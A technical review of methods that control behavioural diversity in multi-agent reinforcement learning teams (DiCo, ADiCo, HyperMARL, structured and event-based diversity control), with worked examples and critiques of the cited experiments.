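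Diversity could help agents during training even when the best policy doesn't require them to behave differently. In an invented game, two agents each choose goal A or goal B. They earn 1 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B and 0 if they choose different goals. The best policy is for both to choose B, so the heterogeneity gain is 0. But if both have learned to choose A, neither can improve the reward by switching alone, and training in small steps keeps them choosing A.

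Now suppose the agents have to differ completely for a while. One goes to each goal, and they earn 0 until the requirement ends. The agent at A can then add 3 to the reward by switching to B, whereas the agent at B can add only 1 by switching to A. Gradient training therefore changes the first agent's choice about three times as fast, and both agents end up at B. The temporary requirement triples the team's reward, although a permanent one would have been the worst possible choice because it would have kept the reward at 0.

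This doesn't always work in larger teams. Suppose four agents earn a reward only if they all choose the same goal. If the requirement leaves two agents at each goal, no agent can change the reward by switching alone, so training doesn't favour either goal. If it leaves three agents at A and one at B, the agent at B can raise the reward by rejoining the others, and the team returns to A, the worse goal.

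## How should the level be chosen?

No level of diversity suits every task. The best targets in the experiments so far range from 0 for pushing a package to 0.6 for tag and 1.33 for the rowboat. Even within two-a-side football, the best target rose from 0.2 without kicking to 0.75 with it. SND has the same units as the actions, so a good value for one task is a poor guide to another. It is also hard to tell from a task's description how far apart the agents' actions should be on average.

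### A target that is too high

A badly chosen level can disrupt training. In the navigation task with two robots and two goals, training became unstable at a target of 1.5, and the robots never settled on the right behaviour.

An average distance between actions (SND) of 1.5 forces the robots to act differently where they should act alike. Suppose each robot pushes with a strength of 1, and their goals lie in opposite directions in half of the situations and in the same direction in the other half. Opposite pushes are 2 apart, so robots that act alike in the other half have an SND of 1. To reach 1.5, they would also have to be 1 apart in that half, which means pushing at 60° to each other when both should go the same way.

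Bettini and colleagues think that requiring robots to differ everywhere also damages learning. The robots never act alike, so they have no data from which to learn that acting alike would bring more reward. This would explain why the differences were spread almost evenly over the map.

The same level may do less harm later in training. In an earlier navigation experiment, unconstrained pairs of robots with separate goals reached an SND of 1.51. The set-ups may not be fully comparable, but those robots could learn where to differ before they became so diverse, whereas a DiCo team has to differ by the full amount from the start.

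### Sweeps and reference points

The simplest way to choose a level is a sweep, in which the researcher trains the team at several targets and keeps the best. A sweep also shows where training becomes unstable, but it requires a lot of training. Patel and Jerath compared nine fixed targets at 12 million training frames each, or 108 million frames per seed.

The winning level's score in a sweep also tends to be too high. If nine levels were equally good, the highest of their nine average scores would be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value by chance. It is safer to train agents at the winning level again with new seeds before reporting its score.

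Bettini and colleagues suggest narrowing the range by training an unconstrained team and measuring its SND. This gives a rough scale but not the best level. The best target in tag was twice the unconstrained SND, while in football and package-pushing the unconstrained teams were too diverse. A sweep should therefore include levels above and below the unconstrained value.

If the researcher knows only whether a team needs more or less diversity, setting a minimum or maximum is safer than setting an exact target, because the level can still change during training within that limit.

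Büchi and colleagues found a way to make sweeps much cheaper. Their network receives the target as one of its inputs, so they can train a team once and then test it at many levels without retraining. The share of tasks that their teams completed stayed high over these ranges:

| Task | Range of good targets |
|---|---|
| Navigation and Reverse Transport | About 0.1 to 10 |
| Dispersion | 0.5 to 1.8 |
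| Football | 0.2 to 1.0 |

For some tasks, then, a rough guess may be enough. But these numbers don't carry over to DiCo, because they refer to Neural Manifold Diversity and to outputs before squashing. Büchi and colleagues still had to choose a target for training, and they suggest automating this choice in future.

### The highest possible SND

If actions have limits and policies are deterministic, SND has a maximum, and any target above it is impossible. To find it, Bettini and colleagues look for the actions $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ that are furthest apart on average:

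$$\max_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n}\;\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad a_{\min}\leq\mu_i\leq a_{\max}$$

For four agents with two-dimensional actions whose components range from −1 to 1, the maximum diversity is 2.28, reached when each agent's action is at a different corner of the square of permitted actions.

At least one arrangement with the highest possible SND has every agent in a corner. If three agents stay still and the fourth moves along a straight line across the square, its distance from each of the others is a convex function of its position. The SND is therefore convex along the line too, so at least one end gives an SND as high as any point in between. Each agent in turn can then move to an edge, and along that edge to a corner, without lowering the SND, as long as it moves in the better direction each time.

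Bettini and colleagues mistakenly call this a convex problem and recommend solving it with CVXPY, an open-source optimisation library. The task is to maximise a convex function over a square. The problem would be convex if the function were being minimised, and any local optimum would then be the best solution overall. CVXPY accepts a function for maximisation only if it is concave, meaning that it curves the other way.

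A local search for the maximum SND can stop at the wrong answer. If two of the four agents are in one corner and two are in the opposite corner, SND is 1.89 and any small movement of the agents lowers it, although the true maximum is 2.28. It is better to check the corners directly. Only the number of agents in each corner matters, so a team of four has 35 arrangements to compare.

The maximum also depends on the size of the team, since there are only four corners to share:

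| Agents | Highest SND for actions between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 or 4 | 2.28 |
| 8 | 1.95 |
| Very many | Approaches 1.71 |

So a target of 2 is possible for four agents but not for eight. Stochastic policies have no such limit, because agents can also differ in their standard deviations, which have no upper bound.

The maximum rules out impossible targets, but a target below it can still be a poor choice. With these limits, two robots could reach an SND of 2.83, almost twice the level that was too high in the navigation task.

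### Retraining at each new target

In 2024, Bettini and colleagues also outlined a way to automate the search. The researcher chooses a measure of performance, $M$, and the value it should reach, $M_{\mathrm{des}}$. The measure can be something other than the return, such as how often the team succeeds after one agent breaks down, which ordinary training doesn't optimise.

The procedure trains the team at one target over several seeds, measures $M$ and calculates the error, $e=M_{\mathrm{des}}-M$. A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, then sets the next target from the current error, its change since the previous round and the sum of all errors so far:

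$$\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}\leftarrow\max\bigl(K_p\,e+K_d\,(e-e_{\mathrm{prev}})+K_i\,e_{\mathrm{accu}},\;0\bigr)$$

The constants $K_p$, $K_d$ and $K_i$ set the weight of each part. Training then starts again at the new target, and the loop ends when the error is small enough.

Suppose the team should succeed in 90% of attempts, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points, and each new diversity target depends only on the sum of the errors so far, multiplied by $K_i=2$. At a diversity target of 0, the team succeeds in 50% of attempts. The error is 0.4, so the next target is 0.8. If the success rate is then 80%, the errors add up to 0.5 and the next target is 1.0. A success rate of 88% at that target would be within the tolerance and end the search. With five seeds per target, this takes 15 complete training runs.

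The main weakness is that the researcher has to know what performance is achievable. If the team can't reach 90% at any level, the errors keep adding up and the loop never ends. Patel and Jerath similarly criticise the procedure for aiming at a performance level the user specifies instead of searching for the best one.

With positive constants, the procedure also relies on more diversity improving performance. In the package-pushing task, a poor result would raise the diversity target, which would make the next result worse and raise the target again. Negative constants would fix this, but choosing the sign requires knowing in advance whether diversity helps.

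### Adjusting the target during training

Patel and Jerath avoid both problems with Adaptive Diversity Control (ADiCo), which searches within a single training run for the level with the highest return.

The method comes from extremum seeking control, which engineers use to tune systems whose best setting is unknown. As MathWorks' *Extremum Seeking Control* describes it, the controller varies a setting in a small sine wave, multiplies the system's response by the same wave, and uses the result to adjust the setting. If performance is better when the setting is slightly higher, the controller raises the setting.

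In ADiCo, the setting is the diversity target. Each cycle $k$ has five steps:

1. The controller takes its current base target, $\hat\theta_k$, and adds a small wave with amplitude $a$ and phase $\phi_k$. The target for this cycle is $\theta_k=\hat\theta_k+a\sin\phi_k$.
2. DiCo holds the team at this target while the agents collect 60,000 frames and update their policies. The updated team then plays 200 test episodes, and $R_k$ is its average return.
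3. A filter removes the general level of the return and keeps recent changes: $h_k=\alpha_h(h_{k-1}+R_k-R_{k-1})$.
4. The controller multiplies the result by the wave: $d_k=\frac{2}{a}h_k\sin\phi_k$. This is positive if the return rose while the target was above its base, or fell while the target was below it.
5. A second filter smooths the result, $g_k=\alpha_l d_k+(1-\alpha_l)g_{k-1}$, and the base target moves in the direction that seems to improve the return: $\hat\theta_{k+1}=\hat\theta_k+\eta g_k$.

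The phase then advances and the next cycle begins. The controller also keeps the targets between zero and a chosen maximum.

For example, suppose the return always equals the target, so that more diversity is better. Let $a=0.1$, $\alpha_h=0.8$, $\alpha_l=0.5$ and $\eta=0.02$, and let the wave advance by a quarter each cycle. The base target and the previous return are both 0.5, and the filters start at zero. The table shows one complete wave.

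| Wave, $\sin\phi$ | Target and return | Filtered change, $h$ | Product, $d$ | Estimated direction, $g$ | New base target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.080 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.516 |
| 0 | 0.516 | −0.003 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.524 |
| −1 | 0.424 | −0.076 | 1.52 | 0.96 | 0.543 |

In the second cycle, the wave raises the target to 0.6 and the return rises by 0.1. The first filter turns this into 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and multiplying by 2/0.1 gives 1.6. After smoothing, the estimate is 0.8, so the base target rises by 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. In the fourth cycle, the wave and the change in return are both negative, so their product is positive and the base target rises again. If more diversity had lowered the return, the products would have been negative and the base target would have fallen.

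### Results on Navigation and Balance

Patel and Jerath tested ADiCo on six configurations of two tasks, each with three agents. In Navigation, they varied the number of goals. In Balance, where the agents carry a ball to a goal on a platform they support, they varied the mass of the ball. They trained the agents with IPPO on five seeds. Each run lasted 12 million frames, which allows 200 cycles, and the target started at 0.

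| Configuration | SND that ADiCo reached |
|---|---|
| Navigation, three goals | About 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Navigation, two goals | About 0.8 |
| Navigation, one goal | Near 0 |
| Balance, ball mass of 2, 3 or 4 | Low |

The Navigation levels are consistent with each other. All three pairs of agents have different goals when there are three goals, but only two pairs do when there are two, because two of the agents share a goal. Two-thirds of 1.2 to 1.3 is 0.80 to 0.87, close to the level that ADiCo found with two goals.

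Patel and Jerath then compared ADiCo with the best of the nine fixed targets, which ran from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 or 0.3. The rewards were similar in all six configurations. Per seed, ADiCo needed 12 million training frames plus at most 4 million for its test episodes, while the sweep of fixed targets needed 108 million training frames.

Unconstrained teams had less consistent rewards in Navigation. In Balance, they became more diverse while their reward fell, and with the heaviest ball their performance collapsed.

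With three goals, the best fixed target was 1.0, lower than the level ADiCo reached. ADiCo's teams finished in about 45 to 50 steps, sooner than the teams with the fixed target, although both had average returns near 1. The exact target may have little effect on the return between these levels.

Patel and Jerath also started ADiCo at 0.5 and 1.0 in this configuration. It again reached 1.2 to 1.3, faster than it had from 0. But all three starting levels were below the final one, so the controller only had to raise the target. In Balance and in Navigation with one goal, it started at or close to the best level and only had to stay there. None of these tests shows whether it can lower a target that starts too high, which a researcher would need it to do after overestimating how much diversity a task needs.

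Another version of ADiCo froze the target once the estimated direction met a stopping rule. The target settled near 0, 0.9 and 1.0 for one, two and three goals, close to the best fixed targets. With three goals, episodes were longer than in the version that kept adjusting it. Patel and Jerath point out that freezing the target stopped both the wave and any further movement of the base target, so it isn't clear which of the two had been helping.

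### When the controller can go wrong

The return also changes because the agents are learning. Steady improvement mostly cancels out over a complete wave, since it counts in favour of a higher target during one half and against it during the other. A sudden improvement doesn't cancel completely. Suppose the agents learned a useful skill just as the wave reached its peak, and this raised the return from 0.5 to 0.6. The controller would raise the base target exactly as in the second row of the table, even if diversity had no effect on the return. Opponents that are also learning would make this problem worse.

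ADiCo can also settle on a level that is only locally best, as Patel and Jerath acknowledge. This is a serious limitation for teams that need diversity to escape a poor strategy. In the invented chasing game, requiring a small distance between the policies only lowered the reward, and the team needed a distance above 1/3 to escape. A controller that started at zero would return there after a small increase lowered the reward. A coarse sweep that included 0.5 would find the better strategy.

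A similar problem can arise because agents need time to learn how to use a new level of diversity. ADiCo measures the return after one round of training at each target, so it could reject a level that lowers the return at first but would raise it later. Navigation doesn't seem to have this problem, since a little more diversity lets the robots move a little closer to their separate goals. Testing ADiCo on tag would be more informative, since a target of 0.3 brought no improvement over the unconstrained team in that game but 0.6 almost doubled the reward.

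The controller has its own settings, including the size and speed of the wave, the two filters and the rate at which the target moves. If these needed retuning for each task, the researcher would lose some of the time saved by not running a sweep.

### Doing without a target

Tessera and colleagues argue that nobody should have to choose a level. They count "manual preset diversity levels" among the complications of earlier methods, along with changes to the training objective and updating agents one at a time. Their alternative, HyperMARL, shares parameters in a way that lets agents become similar or different as the task requires.

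HyperMARL uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network. Each agent $i$ has an embedding, $e^i$, a short list of numbers that training can adjust. The hypernetwork $H$, with parameters $\psi$, turns this list into the weights of the agent's policy:

$$w^i=H_\psi(e^i)$$

A second hypernetwork does the same for the critics. Agents can have different policies only if their embeddings differ. All the agents' experience trains the same hypernetwork, so they can still learn from one another.

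The design addresses the conflict between different agents' updates that holds back labelled policies. In HyperMARL, the observation goes only into the agent's policy and the embedding only into the hypernetwork. The gradient of the return $J$ then splits into two factors:

$$\nabla_\psi J=\sum_i\nabla_\psi H_\psi(e^i)\;\nabla_{w^i}J$$

The second factor averages what each agent learned from its own experience. The first factor, which doesn't depend on the observations, then converts that average into a change to the shared hypernetwork. When Tessera and colleagues fed observations into the hypernetwork as well, performance fell both in Dispersion and in a task where 17 agents control the joints of a simulated human body. This is good evidence that the separation matters and that the benefit doesn't come just from a larger network.

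Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. It matched separate policies in both reward and diversity in a version of Dispersion with discrete actions, and it matched shared policies in simulated battles where acting alike works well. However, it did poorly on Dispersion in a 2026 comparison by Büchi and colleagues.

The embeddings adapted to the task to some extent. In Navigation with four agents, the average cosine distance between them started at 1, fell to 0.88 when all the agents had the same goal, and stayed near 1, at 1.01, when each had its own. The algorithm was not told which version required diversity. However, the 12% fall is modest, and the distance measures the inputs to the hypernetwork rather than the agents' behaviour.

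But HyperMARL still needs tuning. In a battle with 20 agents, the best version with embeddings of 4 numbers won 45% of the time, and the best with 64 won 35%. With the hypernetwork and learning rate held fixed, the gap was sometimes much wider, such as 38% against 12%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the right embedding size could depend on how much diversity the task requires. If so, the researcher still has to choose how much diversity to allow, but through a setting whose effect on behaviour is harder to predict than an SND target's.

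They also compared HyperMARL with DiCo in Navigation. HyperMARL did better, and its lead grew with the size of the team. For two agents with separate goals, they gave DiCo the target of 1.2 from the original experiments. For larger teams, they ran a short sweep:

| Team | Targets tried | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, separate goals | 1.2, 2.4, unconstrained | Unconstrained |
| 8 agents, separate goals | 1.2, 4.8, unconstrained | Unconstrained |
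| 4 agents, some shared goals | 1.2, unconstrained | Unconstrained |
| 8 agents, some shared goals | 1.2, 2.4, unconstrained | Unconstrained |

In these four cases, the team labelled DiCo therefore had no diversity target, so its scores don't show how HyperMARL compares with a well-chosen level. The sweep was also too narrow to find a good level reliably. The targets of 2.4 and 4.8 for separate goals grow in proportion to team size, although SND doesn't require this. If the forces in this task range from −1 to 1, both targets are higher than the diversity that the average actions of four or eight agents can reach. The sweep included no target below 1.2 for teams with some shared goals, which should need less diversity.

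Even so, the failed sweep supports part of their argument, because Tessera and colleagues had the original code and a published target for two agents and still found it hard to choose a level for four.

But some uses of diversity control require a target level. HyperMARL has no mechanism to stop two chasers from both running straight after the evader if small improvements lead them to that strategy. It also has no direct way to train the same team at five measured levels of diversity and compare the strategies that emerge.

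## When is one fixed number for the whole team not enough?

A single SND target is too coarse when it matters which agents differ from which, or when agents have to change roles partway through a task. Yang and colleagues extended DiCo to teams made up of groups, and Büchi and colleagues extended it to changing roles. Each method beat DiCo in its own paper's comparisons, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from controlling diversity more finely.

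### Differences within and between groups

Suppose six robots chase two evaders, and the best plan is for three robots to chase each evader. A target SND of 0.3 allows two groups of three that are 0.5 apart, with no differences inside either group. It also allows six robots that are all 0.3 apart, or five identical robots and one outsider 0.9 away from them. DiCo treats these teams as equally diverse, so which one the robots learn depends on the task reward.

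In Structured Diversity Control (SDC), the researcher divides the team into groups before training. Yang and colleagues then calculate two averages from the agents' deviations. $\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{intra}}$ is the average distance between members of the same group, averaged over the groups. $\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{inter}}$ is the average distance between members of different groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 combines them:

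$$\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{struct}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{intra}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{inter}}$$

The rest works as in DiCo. The algorithm multiplies every deviation by $\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}/\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{struct}}$ and does not change the reward. With two groups of three agents, 6 of the 15 pairs are within a group and 9 are between groups. A weight of 0.6 (9/15) therefore gives ordinary SND, and SDC becomes the same as DiCo.

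Yang and colleagues say that a high weight encourages the groups to specialise. But the rescaling multiplies all the deviations by the same factor, so only training can change the ratio of the differences between groups to the differences within them. The table shows what a target of 0.3 allows for the six robots, assuming deterministic policies.

| How the robots behave | DiCo: within groups | DiCo: between groups | SDC with a weight of 0.9: within groups | SDC with a weight of 0.9: between groups |
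|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group acts as one | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| All pairs are equally far apart | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Each robot has an exact double in the other group | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

With a weight of 0.9, the average distance between groups stays between 0.29 and 0.33, whatever happens inside them. The minimum is slightly higher than DiCo's, but the maximum is lower. A high weight therefore does more to fix the distance between groups than to maximise it.

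Yang and colleagues trained teams with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and found that the distance between groups rose with the weight. But they seem to have measured this distance on the deviations before rescaling, and the overall size of those deviations has no effect on behaviour.

### Seven pursuers and two evaders

Yang and colleagues compared SDC with DiCo on two versions of tag, using IPPO and at least four seeds. In Multi-Pursuer Tag, five, six or seven pursuers form two groups, and each group has to catch one of two evaders. In Shielded Tag, each evader has a shield that the pursuers must wear down, and the episode ends when they have dealt with every evader. A group benefits from acting together to concentrate on one target.

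DiCo and SDC both had a diversity target of 0.3. SDC raised the average reward in Multi-Pursuer Tag by up to 47.1%, and the average number of catches per episode rose from about 41.7 to 61.3. In Shielded Tag, it shortened episodes by up to 12.82%. In recordings, DiCo's pursuers often all chased the same evader, while SDC's split up and chased both.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the structure of the diversity, because both teams had the same total diversity. But the two totals come from different formulas. If the weight was 0.9, as in their test of how accurately SDC meets its target, six pursuers with an SDC target of 0.3 could have an ordinary SND anywhere from 0.20 to 0.34.

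A target of 0.3 may also have been a poor choice for DiCo. In the original game of tag, a target of 0.3 brought no improvement and 0.6 worked much better. The best target may be different in the new games, which have more pursuers, but testing a range of DiCo targets would have made the comparison much more convincing.

Yang and colleagues also gave SDC information that DiCo lacked, by specifying the groups and matching their number to the number of evaders. A simple way to use the same information would be to give each group a single deviation network, so that its members share a policy. Comparing SDC with such a team would show whether it helps to let group members differ a little. When the right groups are unknown, Yang and colleagues suggest learning them from data. They also propose adjusting the weight during training.

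### Roles that change during a run

A team may need different behaviour from the same agent at different times. Büchi and colleagues give the example of a football defender who should push forward only when the team wins the ball. If a drone in a search party loses power, the others should spread out to cover its area. In DiCo, each deviation belongs permanently to one agent. Bettini and colleagues warned in 2023 that highly specialised agents can't swap roles, so a team without spare agents may fail when one breaks down.

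Changing the target during training doesn't solve this problem. Patel and Jerath's controller adjusts how much the agents differ, but it does so over many training updates and still sets one number for the whole team.

Büchi and colleagues change the agents' behaviour when an event occurs. An event is a change in the situation that calls for a different response, such as a door opening, an agent disappearing or a sensor detecting a target. The researcher decides in advance what counts as an event.

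All the agents share one policy network. When an event occurs, a hypernetwork receives every agent's observation, the event and the diversity target, and produces a small adjustment to each agent's policy. The adjustments stay the same until the next event. For behaviour $m$, the policy's output before squashing is

$$z_m(o)=W\phi(o)+c\,D_mC_m\phi(o)$$

Here $\phi(o)$ is the list of features that the shared network extracts from the observation, and $W$ is the network's last layer. The hypernetwork produces the matrices $C_m$ and $D_m$, whose product changes $W$. This is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is also common in fine-tuning language models. The factor $c$ rescales the deviations $D_mC_m\phi(o)$ to meet the diversity target, as in DiCo.

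Changing only the last layer keeps the rescaling exact, because doubling $c$ doubles the distance between any two outputs. If the adjustments came earlier in the network, later nonlinear steps would break this proportionality.

### Neural Manifold Diversity

SND compares named agents. Neural Manifold Diversity (NMD) compares the behaviours in use, whichever agents are carrying them out. If $B$ behaviours are in use and $d$ is the average Wasserstein distance between two of them over a set of observations, the estimate is

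$$\widehat{\mathrm{NMD}}=\frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{m<n}d(\pi_m,\pi_n)$$

NMD uses the same arithmetic as SND, but the results differ for the two agents that swap roles halfway through a run. SND is 0 if one policy has to represent each agent for the whole run, while NMD always equals the distance between the two behaviours.

NMD has its own drawback: a target for it ensures that behaviours vary across the whole batch, but not that the members of any one team differ from each other. This is because Büchi and colleagues calculate NMD from behaviours in many copies of the environment that run at the same time, usually 128. Suppose there are two copies, with two robots in each. If one robot goes left and the other right in both copies, four of the six pairs of behaviours are 2 apart, and NMD is 1.33. NMD is also 1.33 if both robots go left in one copy and both go right in the other, even though team-mates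 then act alike.

### How the constraint changes learning

Büchi and colleagues also analyse what the rescaling does to a learning update. Ordinarily, the update would change the policies' outputs in the direction $g$ that raises the return fastest. But when a deviation changes, the diversity of the team changes too, and so does the factor $c$. Let $u$ be the list of all the deviations, and let $v$ be the direction in which $\widehat{\mathrm{NMD}}$ rises fastest. Taking both effects into account, the gradient of the return with respect to the deviations is

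$$\nabla_uR=c\left(g-\frac{u^\top g}{\widehat{\mathrm{NMD}}}\,v\right)$$

For example, suppose two robots have deviations of 1 and −1, and the target is 2, so $c=1$. Suppose also that the return rises when the first robot pushes harder to the right, and that the second robot's push makes no difference, so $g=(1,0)$. Then $v=(1,-1)$, $u^\top g=1$ and $\widehat{\mathrm{NMD}}=2$, so the gradient is $(1,0)-\tfrac12(1,-1)=(0.5,\,0.5)$. Both robots shift right by the same amount and stay 2 apart. The rescaling removes the part of the update that would have pushed them further apart.

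The paper states this theorem for one deviation at a time. It claims that the matrix

$$P_m=I-\frac{u_m v_m^\top}{\widehat{\mathrm{NMD}}}$$

is a projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. That isn't true in general. In the example, $P_m$ is 1/2 for the first robot, so applying it twice gives 1/4. The proof uses a rule about scaling that holds when all the deviations grow together, but not when only one does. Treating all the deviations jointly, as in the formula for $\nabla_uR$, fixes the problem, and the main conclusion survives.

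The result also assumes that all the policies have the same spread of actions around their means and that the deviations enter the outputs linearly. If the policy squashes its outputs to keep actions within limits, the result is accurate only where the squashing function is nearly linear. The gradient must also account for the change in $c$. Bettini and colleagues added this to DiCo for their football experiments because it made training more stable, so the theorem may not describe how the original version learned.

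Büchi and colleagues conclude that diversity control doesn't interfere with maximising reward, but the example suggests only that the rescaling lets a team improve without leaving its diversity target. Without the constraint, only the first robot would have moved, and the return would have risen twice as fast at the same learning rate. A badly chosen target can still exclude the best policy.

### A comparison on four tasks

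Büchi and colleagues compared their method with DiCo, HyperMARL, a shared policy and Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks (CASH), which generates new policy weights at every time step. They ran each method with five seeds and measured how often the teams completed each task.

| Task | Event-based method | DiCo | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Transport | 100% | High | High, except for the shared policy |
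| Navigation | 96% | Lower completion or longer runs | CASH did well |
| Dispersion | 98% | About 80% | CASH completed about 50%, and the rest did badly |
| Football | Close to 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

In Reverse Transport, the event-based teams also finished soonest, closely followed by DiCo.

Büchi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the median completion rate and the standard deviation over five seeds, both in percentage points.

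| Version | Navigation | Dispersion | Reverse Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.0 ± 0.8 | 98.0 ± 0.9 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Behaviours assigned only at the start | 87.6 ± 3.2 | 85.6 ± 4.6 | 100.0 ± 23.3 |
| SND in place of NMD | 84.9 ± 14.8 | 89.6 ± 5.7 | 99.6 ± 30.5 |
| No diversity control | 84.2 ± 8.9 | 90.6 ± 2.8 | 91.6 ± 37.0 |
| Whole networks in place of small adjustments | 86.7 ± 3.9 | 88.7 ± 4.3 | 61.4 ± 34.2 |

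The event-based method completed 90.6% of Dispersion tasks without diversity control, and controlling diversity added 7 points. DiCo completed about 80%. More than half of the event-based method's lead over DiCo therefore came from something other than diversity control, such as the hypernetwork or the use of events.

Büchi and colleagues conclude that the components mainly make training more reliable. In Reverse Transport, the full method succeeded with all five seeds, while the version without diversity control succeeded with three. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the full method also varied least on the other two tasks. They didn't run these tests on Football, where the full method's lead over DiCo was largest.

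### Why DiCo did worse than before

DiCo's results in this comparison are worse than in its original experiments, but the set-ups were different.

| Task | Earlier experiments | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | MADDPG with a target of 6. Each agent learned to go straight to a different item. | MAPPO with targets up to 2.0. The best was 1.0. |
| Reverse Transport | IDDPG. Teams with targets of 0 and 0.1 learned fastest. | MAPPO. The best target was 0.1, but the shared policy did badly. |
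| Football | Teams of two or five, opponents that gradually became stronger, and a reward for moving the ball forward. | Teams of three, with a reward for scoring. |

In Dispersion, Bettini and colleagues used a target of 6, which pushed the agents apart much more strongly than a target of 1.0 would. Büchi and colleagues never tried a target near 6, and they also used a different learning algorithm, so the two results don't contradict each other.

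The results for Reverse Transport are harder to reconcile, because a shared policy was among the best methods in 2024 and the worst in 2026. The package may have been harder to move in the later version, where one agent could barely shift it alone, and the algorithms also differed. A target of 0 gives every agent the shared policy, so this reversal shows how much the value of diversity can depend on details of the task and the training.

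DiCo's failure at Football is the most surprising result, because Bettini and colleagues had trained successful teams of two and five. The later teams may have failed because they had less help in training. They seem to have faced full-strength opponents from the start and received little reward until they scored.

DiCo also had different training settings from the other methods in Football. It trained on 192 matches at once instead of 256, and its discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, was 0.9 instead of 0.99. At 0.9, a goal 50 steps away is worth 0.5% of its full value, compared with 61% at 0.99. Büchi and colleagues may have chosen these settings because they suited DiCo best, but the low discount factor could still explain much of DiCo's failure when the main reward comes from goals.

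Another advantage of the event-based method is that its hypernetwork receives the whole team's observations. This matters most in Navigation, where each agent has only a short-range sensor. But it also makes the agents depend on a central computer whenever an event occurs, as Büchi and colleagues acknowledge.

Differences in set-up may also explain why HyperMARL did badly in Dispersion, where it had earlier matched separate policies. Tessera and colleagues' agents chose from a list of actions, whereas those in the 2026 comparison applied continuous forces. Tessera and colleagues also trained their agents for 20 million time steps, compared with about 10 million in the 2026 comparison, if each of its 400 training rounds ran all 128 copies for 200 steps.

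### Opening a door in the right order

The Pressure Plate task requires agents to change roles. Three agents have to reach a goal behind a door that opens only while an agent is standing on a pressure plate. One agent holds down the plate on the near side while the other two go through. One of those two then has to hold down a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can follow. All three then go to the goal.

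Only the event-based method solved this task. When Büchi and colleagues assigned behaviours only at the start, the first agent kept its role and stayed stuck behind the door.

An agent can't always tell from its current observation which stage the task has reached, so it needs memory. In the event-based method, the adjustment from the last event serves as that memory. A fixed policy without memory can't keep track of the stage, however diverse the team is. Büchi and colleagues accept that a policy with enough memory could represent the same solution, but argue that their method makes it easier to learn. CASH had a memory component and still failed, but it was also unstable on other tasks because it regenerated its policy at every step. Adding memory to DiCo would better test whether the events themselves are necessary.

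The trained team also coped with some events it had not met before. Büchi and colleagues removed the agent that first reached the second plate, and a player at a random moment in Football. In both tasks, the remaining agents took over and the team still did far better than the other methods. DiCo has no comparable way to reassign a missing agent's deviation.

### Changing the target during a run

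In Wind Flocking, a large agent and a small one travel against the wind, and the large agent can shield the small one. Because the diversity target is an input to the hypernetwork, Büchi and colleagues could change it during a run. As they raised it between steps 20 and 120, the agents moved further apart. When they lowered it below its starting value, the agents were closer together again by step 170.

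This gives much more direct control than DiCo does. If someone changed a DiCo team's scaling factor after training, the agents would be using policies they had never practised at the new level of diversity. In Wind Flocking, the target also visibly affects the agents' positions, which partly addresses the concern that different actions may not lead to different outcomes.

But a wider formation isn't necessarily better, particularly if the small agent loses its shelter. The example shows that an operator can use the target to change the formation, though the operator still has to know which one is best.

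### Beyond simulated robots with continuous actions

No published experiment appears to set the diversity level of a team of physical robots, language-model agents or agents with discrete actions. The nearest examples measure diversity without setting it, or vary something other than behaviour.

To measure the SND of their Dispersion teams, which take discrete actions, Tessera and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. They did not hold any of these teams' SND at a chosen level.

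The closest evidence from physical robots is still the 2023 corridor experiment by Bettini and colleagues, which did not set the robots' diversity. In their football study, they leave tests on real robots to future work, and Yang and colleagues plan to try SDC on robots and drones.

Research on language-model teams uses other kinds of diversity. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) gives each agent a persona with human demographic traits and compares teams with different mixtures of personas. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) is about measuring the differences between models to select a team. A researcher can choose the personas and models, but two agents with different personas may still give much the same answers. To hold such a team at a set level of diversity, a researcher would need to measure how far apart its answers are and adjust that distance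 during training. DiCo's rescaling would not be exact here, because language models choose each word from a list of probabilities and so have the same softmax problem as other agents with discrete actions.
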